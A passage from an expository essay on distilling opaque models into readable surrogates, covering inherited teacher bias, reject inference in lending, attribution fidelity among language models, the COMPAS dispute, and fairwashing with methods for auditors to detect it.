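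Yamamoto and Wainwright's theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts a case from its similarity to known cases and uses a penalty to keep the fitted curve smooth. The teacher's penalty is fixed too high, and the teacher's bias doesn't shrink with more data. The student's penalty can be set freely. Yamamoto and Wainwright construct problems where the average squared error of soft matching stays above a constant, no matter how large the sample is or how well the student is tuned. On the same problems, the error of residual-as-teacher falls at the fastest rate any method can achieve. That rate depends on how smooth the true pattern is and how the two sets of cases differ. In one example without covariate shift, using a thousand times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of a hundred.

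The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that every biased teacher causes one. Simulations with other kernels and with small neural networks gave similar results. In another test, a linear classifier was the student and had to classify blurred or pixelated photographs of ten kinds of object. Soft matching did slightly better when the distortion was mild, but residual-as-teacher overtook it as the distortion increased, especially when the teacher was a very small network with a strong bias.

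The method suits a teacher that smooths too much. It would not help if the network added 6 points for area B to whatever it was trained on, because the extra points would also corrupt the corrections and leave the student 6 points too low instead of 6 too high. The lender must also be able to retrain the teacher, so it can't use the method on a score bought from an outside company. It also needs real outcomes from people who have the same risks, given their inputs, as the people it wants to score.

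### A faithful student that predicts worse

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example of how large the inherited error can be on real data. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model, the surrogate, to the network's predictions and another directly to the real costs. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 on the network's predictions, meaning that it accounted for 92% of their variation. On real costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the direct linear model and 0.67 for the surrogate.

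The surrogate and the direct model have the same form, so a reader would find them equally transparent. If both were fitted and scored on the same rows, the equation for linear students accounts for the gap in their accuracy exactly. The direct model has the smallest squared error of any linear model on those rows, and the surrogate does worse by the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That part would be 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variation in costs.

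This is surprisingly large, since the network's entire error is only 0.13 of the variation. It would mean that about 85 percent of the network's squared error was linear, and that adding a linear correction would have raised its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network would rarely have so much linear error left. Eshbaugh doesn't state how he split the insurance data between training and testing, and using different rows for different models could explain some of the gap. The result is good evidence that a faithful surrogate can predict worse than a direct model, but the size of the difference may not carry over to other data.

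In Eshbaugh's other experiment, on Californian house prices, the models learned from districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes. Within that range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's, but in the richest tenth of districts it was 0.086 smaller. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so it did not reflect the surrogate's change from the worse predictor to the better one.

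### When a biased teacher still helps

A least-squares student cannot beat the outcome model on the training rows, whatever teacher it learns from. A good teacher can help it do so on new cases by smoothing out noise. For example, a borrower with a 10 percent risk appears in the records as either a default or a repayment, but the teacher supplies a figure near 10 percent. The student inherits the teacher's systematic errors, while errors unrelated to the inputs mostly average out.

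In the lender's example, the student's coefficient for area B is always wrong by 0.06. The outcome model's coefficient is right on average, but with *n* borrowers in each area it has a variance of 0.18/*n*. The two have equal expected squared error when 0.18/*n* = 0.06², or *n* = 50. With fewer than 50 borrowers in each area, the lender gets a better estimate from the biased network. If the network were off by only 0.01, it would give the better estimate with fewer than 1,800 borrowers per area. This supports FICO's use of a teacher for a portfolio with very few defaults, as long as the teacher's bias is small. The teacher may itself need plenty of data to achieve a small bias.

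Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, found that distillation reduced noise but passed on systematic error. They simulated pupils for whom they knew the true benefit of an intervention, estimated the benefits with a standard machine-learning method (the teacher), and trained a small language model (the student) on those estimates. The student's estimates correlated better with the truth than the teacher's did, at 0.72 against 0.65. But the teacher understated the differences between pupils, and the student understated them slightly more. When the intervention helped about 97 percent of pupils, the teacher wrongly recommended it to 93 percent of those it would clearly harm, and the student recommended it to all of them. The student in this experiment was a language model, however, not a transparent model.

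Students can also become more biased than their teachers. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied neural networks that rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. They trained image and language models of several sizes in nine ways, eight of them designed to discourage shortcuts. They measured reliance on shortcuts as the difference between a model's scores on ordinary test cases and on cases where the shortcut fails.

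Distilled students usually relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. The gap between their scores on ordinary and hard cases was also larger than for models of the same size trained without a teacher, because distillation raised scores on the ordinary cases but barely changed scores on the hard ones. A larger teacher could widen this gap, which rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points for the smallest students under standard training. In some cases, though, students answered correctly where their teachers failed.

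Cheng and colleagues suggest that small students lack the capacity to follow much larger teachers. The additive student in the table above was similarly limited. It couldn't express the exception for long histories, so it penalised everyone in area B. But the students in these experiments were all neural networks, so it is still unclear how often short trees or scorecards amplify a teacher's bias.

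### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders were training scorecards on a model's guesses long before the term "distillation" was in use. A scorecard has to judge everyone who applies, but refused applicants have no repayment record. In reject inference, lenders estimate how these applicants would have repaid and add them to the training data. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) treats this as a sample selection problem. Whether someone gets a loan is related to how they would repay it, so a model that ignores the selection is missing a variable.

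A network's guessed labels can easily outnumber the recorded outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub in which the American online lender issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and turned down 337,277 applications. If a network filled in the missing outcomes, it would supply 86 percent of the labels. With the same mix in both postal areas, a 6-point error would appear in the scorecard as a coefficient of about 0.05, even though the training data included every real outcome.

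*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. The first, hard cutoff augmentation, scores refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones and labels everyone above a risk cutoff as a defaulter. This can greatly magnify an error. With a cutoff of 15 percent, the lender's network would label every refused applicant in area B a defaulter and every one in area A a repayer, so a 6-point error would become a 100-point difference between the areas.

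The second method, parcelling, groups refused applicants by score and labels a share of each group as defaulters. The lender can raise that share if it believes refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. The scorecard then reflects the lender's assumption, but it is hard to see how that assumption affects any one coefficient.

Either method may be reasonable if past decisions depended only on inputs that are still on file, because accepted and refused applicants with the same inputs then carry the same risk. This assumption fails if, for example, staff refused people because of court judgments that aren't among the model's inputs. Ignoring the refused applicants isn't safe in that case either. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) simulated outcomes that were missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves, and found that an estimate from the complete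 records was off by about 0.50 with both 500 and 8,000 cases.

Few researchers can check such guesses against real outcomes, but Kozodoi and colleagues could because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. In this group 66 percent failed to repay, compared with 39 percent of the applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models on the ordinary loans, handling 18,047 refused applications in various ways, and tested the models on the random group. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. The last column gives the default rate among the applicants a model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

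| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Defaults among accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9 |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0 |
| Selective labelling | 0.817 | 22.1 |

The two common methods ranked applicants slightly better than a model that ignored the refusals, but would have led to slightly more defaults. Selective labelling, the researchers' own method, did better on both measures. It drops the refused applicants who differ most from the accepted ones, because guesses about them are least reliable, and those so similar that they add little. It then labels only the cases with the most extreme scores. It reverses the lender's arrangement by using a simple logistic regression to guess the labels, because it extrapolates more sensibly, and training an opaque tree ensemble on the result. Kozodoi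 and colleagues describe the potential of reject inference as modest. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some in the field attribute any benefit to chance.

Without a random group, a lender could easily miss the problem. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a model on previously accepted applicants gave an estimated default rate of 1.4 percent among its future borrowers, when the true rate was 21 percent. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) proposes that lenders approve a small fraction of the people they would otherwise refuse. In its experiments on three data sets, approving 2 to 5 percent of them was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost, although approving none looked best when judged by ordinary accuracy.

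Even with a small random sample, the lender can correct the network's error as well as detect it. *Beyond Hard Labels* describes a family of methods, including prediction-powered inference, that use a few trusted labels to correct an analysis based on many predicted ones. For a linear scorecard, the lender can regress the network's error on the inputs within the sample and subtract the resulting coefficients from the scorecard's. Two percent of LendingClub's refusals would be about 6,700 loans. If these were split evenly between areas A and B, the lender could measure the network's 6-point error with a standard error of about 0.7 points. With only 100 loans in each area, the standard error would be about 4 points, too large to distinguish the network's error from chance.

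## If two models agree on answers, do they share reasons?

The lender can count how often its scorecard and network agree, and it can use a random sample of loans to estimate how much of the network's error the scorecard has inherited. Neither figure shows whether the two models rely on the same inputs. This matters most when the scorecard is a surrogate, because the lender then gives the scorecard's points as the reasons for the network's decisions.

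### How one input can stand in for another

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity to a black box can still use entirely different inputs. Their example has two inputs that always have the same value. The black box answers yes when the second input is zero or more, and the explanation answers yes when the first input is zero or more, so they agree on every case.

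Two models can agree on most answers for different reasons even when the inputs they rely on don't match exactly. Suppose the lender's network approves homeowners when house prices in their postal area are above average, and a surrogate predicts approval when their own house is worth more than average. If area prices and house values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the models agree on about 90 percent of applicants. When an applicant owns an expensive house in a cheap area, the network refuses them because of the area, while the surrogate predicts approval.

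The substitution is even harder to notice in scores. Let the network's score be *x*₂, the area's house prices, and let the surrogate move a share *a* of the weight to *x*₁, the value of the applicant's own house, with both measured in standard deviations. The surrogate's error is then *a*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), so

share of the variation lost = 2*a*²(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.95, a surrogate that puts half the weight on an input the network never uses still reproduces 97.5 percent of the variation in the network's scores.

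Least squares would find the right weights here, because the score is a linear function of the two inputs and the surrogate has both. It can't find them if the surrogate lacks the area's prices, or if the network's score is nonlinear in a way the surrogate can't represent. The fit then partly compensates by changing the weight on a correlated input.

Changing one input while holding the other fixed can tell such models apart. If the two values varied independently across applicants, the network and the surrogate above would agree only half the time. TREPAN's artificial patients partly help with this, because the algorithm draws each input separately.

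A surrogate's reasons also depend on which cases it covers. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, trained a neural network on a toy problem with two inputs and fitted simple linear classifiers to its answers around one case. The first input's coefficient was positive when the classifier covered a wide region but negative in narrower regions, where fidelity was higher. A reader who saw only one of these classifiers could easily misjudge the network's behaviour elsewhere.

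### Eleven language models on the same questions

Outsiders can't inspect closed language models such as GPT-4o, so many researchers study open ones and hope their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The study calls the open model a surrogate, although nobody trained it to copy the closed one.

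Their main test was BoolQ, a set of short passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each of 3,270 questions they recorded the model's log-odds,

*ℓ* = log P(true) − log P(false).

They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt, which also contained the instructions and the question, and recorded how far the log-odds moved:

attribution of a sentence = *ℓ*(whole prompt) − *ℓ*(prompt without the sentence).

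If a model's log-odds are 3 with the whole prompt and 1 without one sentence, that sentence has an attribution of 2. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across all questions. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions across all 27,516 deletions. Each equals 1 when one model's values are an exact straight-line function of the other's.

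Across the 55 pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Prediction fidelity was higher in every pair. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution fidelity, since five repeat runs put the highest attainable value at 0.91 or more. The models did agree to some extent on which sentences mattered. When Chlenski and colleagues considered only sentences from the passages, attribution fidelity was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when they shuffled one model's attributions among comparable sentences. Median attribution fidelity was only 0.17 when they deleted single words instead of sentences.

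Changing the instructions had even less consistent effects. On 400 questions from another test, all about whether one statement follows from another, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84. But when the instructions changed, the shifts in the two models' log-odds were nearly unrelated, with squared correlations below 0.1.

It would be easy to conclude that models agree on answers more than on reasons. But the two measures aren't on the same scale, as a further comparison by Chlenski and colleagues shows:

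| Questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap, and also requiring both models to be right reverses it. This happens because two competent models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which is enough to make their log-odds strongly correlated. Suppose half the statements are true, and each model's log-odds average 2.5 standard deviations above zero for true statements and 2.5 below for false ones. Prediction fidelity would then be 0.74 even if the models' confidence within each group were unrelated. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the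 same question, so this effect largely cancels out.

It is safer to conclude that high prediction fidelity can come mostly from both models answering correctly, and that their reasons overlap only in part. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing among candidate surrogates, because the pairs that ranked high on it also ranked high on overlap in reasons.

The overlap also varies between questions. Chlenski and colleagues identified the sentence of the passage that influenced each model most. On the one-third of questions where the open model Qwen 2.5-14B relied most heavily on a single sentence, GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent on the rest. On that same third, picking a sentence at random would have matched 29 percent of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63 percent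 of the time.

Mistakes are harder to explain this way. Within the same third of questions, when a closed model answered wrongly, it shared a top sentence with Qwen in 66 to 80 percent of cases if Qwen had made the same mistake, but in only 40 to 49 percent if Qwen was right. An auditor who wants to know why a closed model made a mistake may therefore learn little from an open model that answered correctly.

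The models in these pairs were trained separately, not as teachers and students, and all eleven were opaque. A scorecard fitted to a network's scores might share more of the network's reasons than these pairs did, because it is trained to match those scores, or fewer, because an additive scorecard can't express everything the network does. The lender therefore can't use 0.45 as an estimate and has to measure attribution fidelity on its own models. If it still has the network, it can change one input at a time and compare how the two models' scores move.

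### Faithful explanations that mislead

In an early test of what happens when people rely on a surrogate whose reasons are wrong, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 inputs a bail model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often chose earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

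The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and leaving out the two inputs the students wanted. They called it a black box but made it a readable set of rules, so that they could show it to some participants and test whether people who understood it would trust it. They also fitted three surrogates to its answers, with different restrictions on the inputs. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

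| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity (%) | Students who trusted the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100 | 9.1 |
| First surrogate | no | no | 97.3 | 70 |
| Second surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9 | 10 |
| Third surrogate | no | yes | 98.2 | 88 |

Each group had only about ten students, so one answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points, but the differences are far larger. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender were present. All of the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

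The surrogates could leave out race and gender with little loss of fidelity because other inputs carried much of the same information. Researchers now call the deliberate use of such surrogates fairwashing, but a surrogate can mislead in the same way unintentionally, for instance if the analyst has no data on race. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different views of the model, including its behaviour by race and gender, and only one trusted it.

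Outside such experiments, people usually can't read the black box to check the explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They warn that how plausible people find an explanation may not match how faithful it is to the model. If an explanation looks odd, a reader can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

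### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin sees this as a reason not to explain opaque models at all. Any explanation short of an exact copy must be wrong somewhere, and readers don't know where, so they can't tell whether to trust the explanation or the model. If an exact copy exists, as with the born-again trees, Rudin would say the original was interpretable all along.

Rudin considers it a more important problem that an explanation can agree with a model almost perfectly and still use completely different inputs. Models that predict arrests usually depend on age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A surrogate could therefore reproduce many predictions with a rule about race, and imply that the model predicts a defendant's arrest "because they are black" when the model never used race. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries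 of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example is an analysis by the American news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The regression predicts whether COMPAS scored a defendant medium or high rather than low, using race, sex, age, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

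The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.6. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no earlier or later offences, being black raises the probability of a higher score from 17.9 to 25.9 percent. This increase is the source of ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

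Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the regression and also found a large coefficient for race. But they argue that this coefficient doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race, because the regression assumes that age has a linear effect, and COMPAS seems to use age nonlinearly.

They inferred the effect of age from the lowest scores. According to the company's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. Someone with no criminal history before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, and the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. This edge was curved, with the raw score falling by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 a year until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

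ProPublica's published table uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than a straight line, so the objection is wrong as stated. A weaker version still holds. On the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old gets about 0.34 points more than a 33-year-old, but both are in ProPublica's middle band. Those are the median ages of the black and white defendants in the data, respectively, so the estimated effect of race could include part of the effect of age that the bands miss.

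Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the curve and tried to predict the rest of the score with four methods, each with and without race. The most accurate method had a typical error of 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. For every model that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

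This evidence has the same weakness as ProPublica's. If race is correlated with the other inputs, the accuracy of a model with or without race can't prove whether COMPAS uses it. Rudin and colleagues accept that they can't verify their reconstruction. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they expect to be highly correlated with race. They raise a similar objection to an audit that distilled COMPAS into an additive model, whose inputs may have stood in for questionnaire answers that the auditors didn't see.

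Some of ProPublica's findings don't depend on how COMPAS works. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45 percent of the black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule based on age alone also produces a gap of about 10 points. Their reply challenges what the gap implies about fairness, but not that the gap exists. The 45 percent increase from the regression is also defensible as a summary of the scores, which is how Rudin would have people describe such results, but it is doubtful as a claim about what COMPAS computes.

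### Can a simplified explanation still help?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations against this kind of objection by comparing them with scientific models. Scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate misrepresentations of what they study. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space, but students still learn from it how pressure depends on temperature. Fleisher argues that a surrogate can likewise give people an adequate understanding of an opaque model without matching all its outputs or computing them in a similar way.

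This argument is a good answer to the complaint that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a useful map or theory is wrong somewhere too. But it doesn't make every surrogate acceptable. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, which briefly makes the same argument, limits the claim to "when things go well".

*SIDEs* (2024) gives an example of a bad idealisation. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later dropped the assumption because it attributed too much pollution to farms and too little to highways. Falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the Dutch model, since the ideal gas law is also false.

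The simplification seems to matter when it changes the answer to the question people are asking. A surrogate that leaves out a few minor inputs may still show an applicant roughly how the lender's network treats debt. One that attributes the effect of postal area to the applicant's house value is more like the Dutch model, because it assigns the effect to the wrong cause. It could help someone who only wants to predict the network's decisions, but not an applicant who wants to contest one or a regulator who wants to know whether the network uses postal area.

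### What changes when the student takes over

Low attribution fidelity is no longer a fault once the scorecard replaces the network. The scorecard's reasons may even be better than the network's, and an applicant can check all of them.

Suppose a court in the bail experiment replaced the untrustworthy model with the third surrogate, which 88 percent of students found reassuring. The court could truthfully say that its rules don't use race or gender. Yet about 98 percent of defendants would get the same classification as under the untrustworthy model, which did use race or gender. Someone reading the rules could see exactly how an earlier jail term counts against a defendant, but not that this was learned from a model that used race.

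## Can a readable surrogate make an unfair model look fair?

Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogates misled people about which inputs a model used. A surrogate can also mislead them about the model's results, such as how often a lender approves applicants from different groups.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, judge results by demographic parity, which holds when a model gives the favourable answer equally often in both groups:

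Pr[approved | group A] = Pr[approved | group B].

They measure unfairness as the absolute difference between the two rates, which in lending is the approval gap. They define fairwashing as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values, and count a surrogate as fairwashing if it has high fidelity to the model it explains but a much smaller gap.

### How a few disagreements can hide a large gap

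If the surrogate and the teacher disagree on 10 percent of a group, their approval rates for that group can differ by at most 10 points, and they differ by the full 10 only if every disagreement goes the same way. The approval gap is the difference between two such rates, so in the worst case the errors in the two groups add up. With *d*(A) and *d*(B) as the disagreement rates within the groups,

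|surrogate's gap − teacher's gap| ≤ *d*(A) + *d*(B).

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove exactly how the surrogate's gap in approval rates between two groups differs from the teacher's. Each person scores +1 if only the surrogate approves them, −1 if only the teacher does, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two models' gaps equals the difference between the groups' average scores.

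Suppose the lender's network approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and group B makes up a fifth of applicants. The table shows how two surrogates could treat 1,000 applicants if they differ from the network only by approving people in group B whom it refused.

| Model | Approved in A (of 800) | Approved in B (of 200) | Gap (points) | Overall fidelity (%) | Fidelity in B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
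| Network | 480 | 80 | 20 | – | – |
| Surrogate that differs on 20 people | 480 | 100 | 10 | 98 | 90 |
| Surrogate that differs on 40 people | 480 | 120 | 0 | 96 | 80 |

A surrogate that differs from the network on 2 percent of all cases can show half the gap, and one that differs on 4 percent can show none. In general, a surrogate must change a share of answers at least equal to the reduction in the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants. If group B were only 5 percent of applicants, a surrogate with 99 percent fidelity could hide the whole 20-point gap. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the same minimum for a company that alters its answers to an auditor.

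Overall fidelity is therefore a poor guide to fidelity in a small group, so a lender should report fidelity for each group separately. A reader should add the two disagreement rates, not just check that they are equal. If a surrogate refused 10 percent of group A, all of whom the network had approved, and approved 10 percent of group B, all of whom the network had refused, it would have 90 percent fidelity in both groups. It would also approve half of each group and show no gap.

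A surrogate's fidelity can differ between groups even when nobody has manipulated it. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four common explanation methods on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The average difference in fidelity between groups reached 7 percent, and fidelity for the worst-served group was as much as 21 percent below the overall figure. Training that gave more weight to poorly served groups reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

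### The experiments of 2019 and 2021

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues first tested how far a surrogate's gap can depart from its teacher's. Their teachers were two random forests. One predicted whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000, and the other whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. For each forest, the researchers imagined a group of people who challenge its decisions and demand an explanation, and fitted rule lists to its predictions for that group.

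On the census data, the forest's gap between men and women was 13 points. Of the rule lists that cut this gap by at least half, the best had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8 percent. On the defendant data, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8.0, with a fidelity of 74.8 percent. A tool that ranks inputs by their influence placed gender second for the census forest and last for its surrogate.

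The census result is more worrying, because an auditor could reasonably reject a surrogate that misstates the decision for a quarter of defendants. Hiding 7.2 points requires changing only 3.6 percent of answers even when the groups are the same size, so much of the census surrogate's 9.2 percent disagreement probably came from the limits of a short rule list.

Explanations of single decisions left even more freedom. The researchers looked at 2,634 women to whom the census forest had given the unfavourable answer. For each, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the forest and showed no gap among similar people.

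A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), used four data sets, four kinds of black box (a neural network and three kinds of tree ensemble), and three kinds of surrogate (logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees). It also added three fairness measures that take real outcomes into account. For every black box and fairness measure, logistic regressions exceeded the fidelity given in the table's last column while showing less than half the black box's unfairness.

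| Data set | People | Groups compared | Black boxes' gap in demographic parity (points) | Surrogates' fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | women and men | 16–17 | above 92 |
| Marketing | 41,175 | ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 | above 96 |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | black and white defendants | 24–28 | above 81 |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | women and men | 2–3 | above 90 |

These surrogates were nearly as faithful as ones fitted without any limit on unfairness, so an auditor who checked only fidelity would have had little reason to suspect them. The Default Credit result matters least because the original gap was only 2 or 3 points, so halving it hides very little unfairness.

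An auditor may not be able to expose a misleading surrogate by testing it on other people. In the 2021 experiments, most surrogates had similar fidelity and similar gaps on people outside the group they were fitted to. Many also kept high fidelity when the researchers swapped the black box for another. In the example they highlight, a surrogate of a neural network had 95 percent fidelity to it and 93 to 95 percent to the three tree ensembles. That example is weak evidence of fairwashing, though, because the surrogate only had to reduce a 6-point difference in false-positive rates to 5.

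### Telling a manipulated surrogate from a poor one

A surrogate can have a smaller gap than its teacher even if the company is honest. Suppose a surrogate approves 90 percent of the people whom the network approved and 10 percent of those whom it refused, with the same rates in both groups. It approves 58 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proved that an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates in both groups will understate an unfair model's gap.

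Their detection method, FRAUD-Detect, compares the surrogate's error rates across groups. For each group, it calculates what share of the black box's approvals the surrogate repeats and what share of its refusals the surrogate turns into approvals. In the lender's example, the surrogate with no gap approves none of the applicants the black box refused in group A but a third of those in group B (40 out of 120). The method combines these differences into one number, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and flags the surrogate if that number exceeds a threshold. It can also detect the surrogate with 90 percent fidelity in both groups, because that surrogate's errors go in opposite directions in the two groups.

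In tests on three data sets, this number rose as the surrogates' gaps shrank. For decision trees fitted to a random forest on the COMPAS data, it quadrupled when the gap fell by half. But the method depends heavily on the threshold, which has to be high enough to avoid flagging honest surrogates, whose errors vary with the data and the models. One black box had a gap of 21.4 points. At a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the test could pass with a surrogate that showed no gap. At 0.1, the smallest gap that passed was 10.7 points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call the method robust to such a company, but the company could still hide half the gap at the stricter threshold.

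The auditor also needs access to the surrogate, the black box's real decisions for a set of people, and those people's group membership. The decisions and group membership are enough to calculate the black box's gap for those people without FRAUD-Detect. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether the company manipulated its explanation, which may matter for a penalty.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of gaps among all surrogates with similar fidelity. If every faithful surrogate has a gap close to the black box's, a company has little room to choose a flattering one. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. The range measures the opportunity for fairwashing but can't show whether a particular company took it.

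An auditor could also fit its own surrogate, but would need many answers from the black box. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on a language classifier, a surrogate needed about 500 to 750 queries before its estimate of the disparity between groups matched the black box's actual disparity. With 300 answers from each group, the lender's auditor could estimate the 20-point gap directly, with a standard error of 4 points.

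Researchers have made some progress in detecting manipulation in other kinds of explanation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a test that picked out the correct explanation in a simulated attack, but it applies to rankings of a model's inputs, not to surrogate models. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. They found cherry-picking hard to detect even with full access to the explanation procedure, because many valid explanations exist for each decision. In their invented example, a lender tells a woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, although being a man would have been enough. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts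 to catch manipulation afterwards. For surrogates, a regulator could fix the type of model, the data and the fitting method before the lender sees any results.

### When the company also supplies the decisions

So far we have assumed that the auditor has a reliable record of the black box's decisions. If the auditor has to ask the company for those decisions, the company can produce them with a fairer stand-in model and keep using the unfair one for its customers. Most detection work from 2025 and 2026 deals with this broader kind of fairwashing.

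In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor suspects manipulation if the company gets too many of them wrong. The set has to be private because a company with access to it could choose answers that were both fair and accurate enough to pass. They argue that FRAUD-Detect has this weakness, since the company knows the method's reference decisions.

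In experiments on American employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Honest models were wrong on roughly 10 to 20 percent of cases, so the auditor had to tolerate many errors, and a company could hide its changes among them. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, prevented this in only one of four settings, an easy task where accurate models made few mistakes. An auditor of lenders would also not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

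Another approach compares what the company tells the auditor with what it tells the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one source, controlled by the company, can't detect a stand-in model that meets the fairness requirement. The paper also simulates a company whose stand-in turns about a third of women's unfavourable answers into favourable ones. The auditor checked 127 of 750 queries against the answers given to the public, inferring gender from first names with 94.2 percent accuracy, and detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time. This works only if the company can't recognise the auditor among its ordinary users. The auditor also has to measure the accuracy of the matching independently, or the company could pass off its manipulation as matching errors.

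Godinot and colleagues instead hide the auditor's questions from the company. The company first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of those answers through a cryptographic protocol that prevents the company from learning which ones. The auditor already knows the company's true answers for a few of the cases, so an altered answer to any of these exposes the manipulation.

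They calculated the chance of catching a company that wants to hide half its gap from an auditor with 50 such known answers:

| Data and groups | Ordinary audit (%) | Hidden questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68 | 90 |
| Credit-card defaults, gender | 20 | 36 |
| Hate speech, language | 1.5 | 2.8 |

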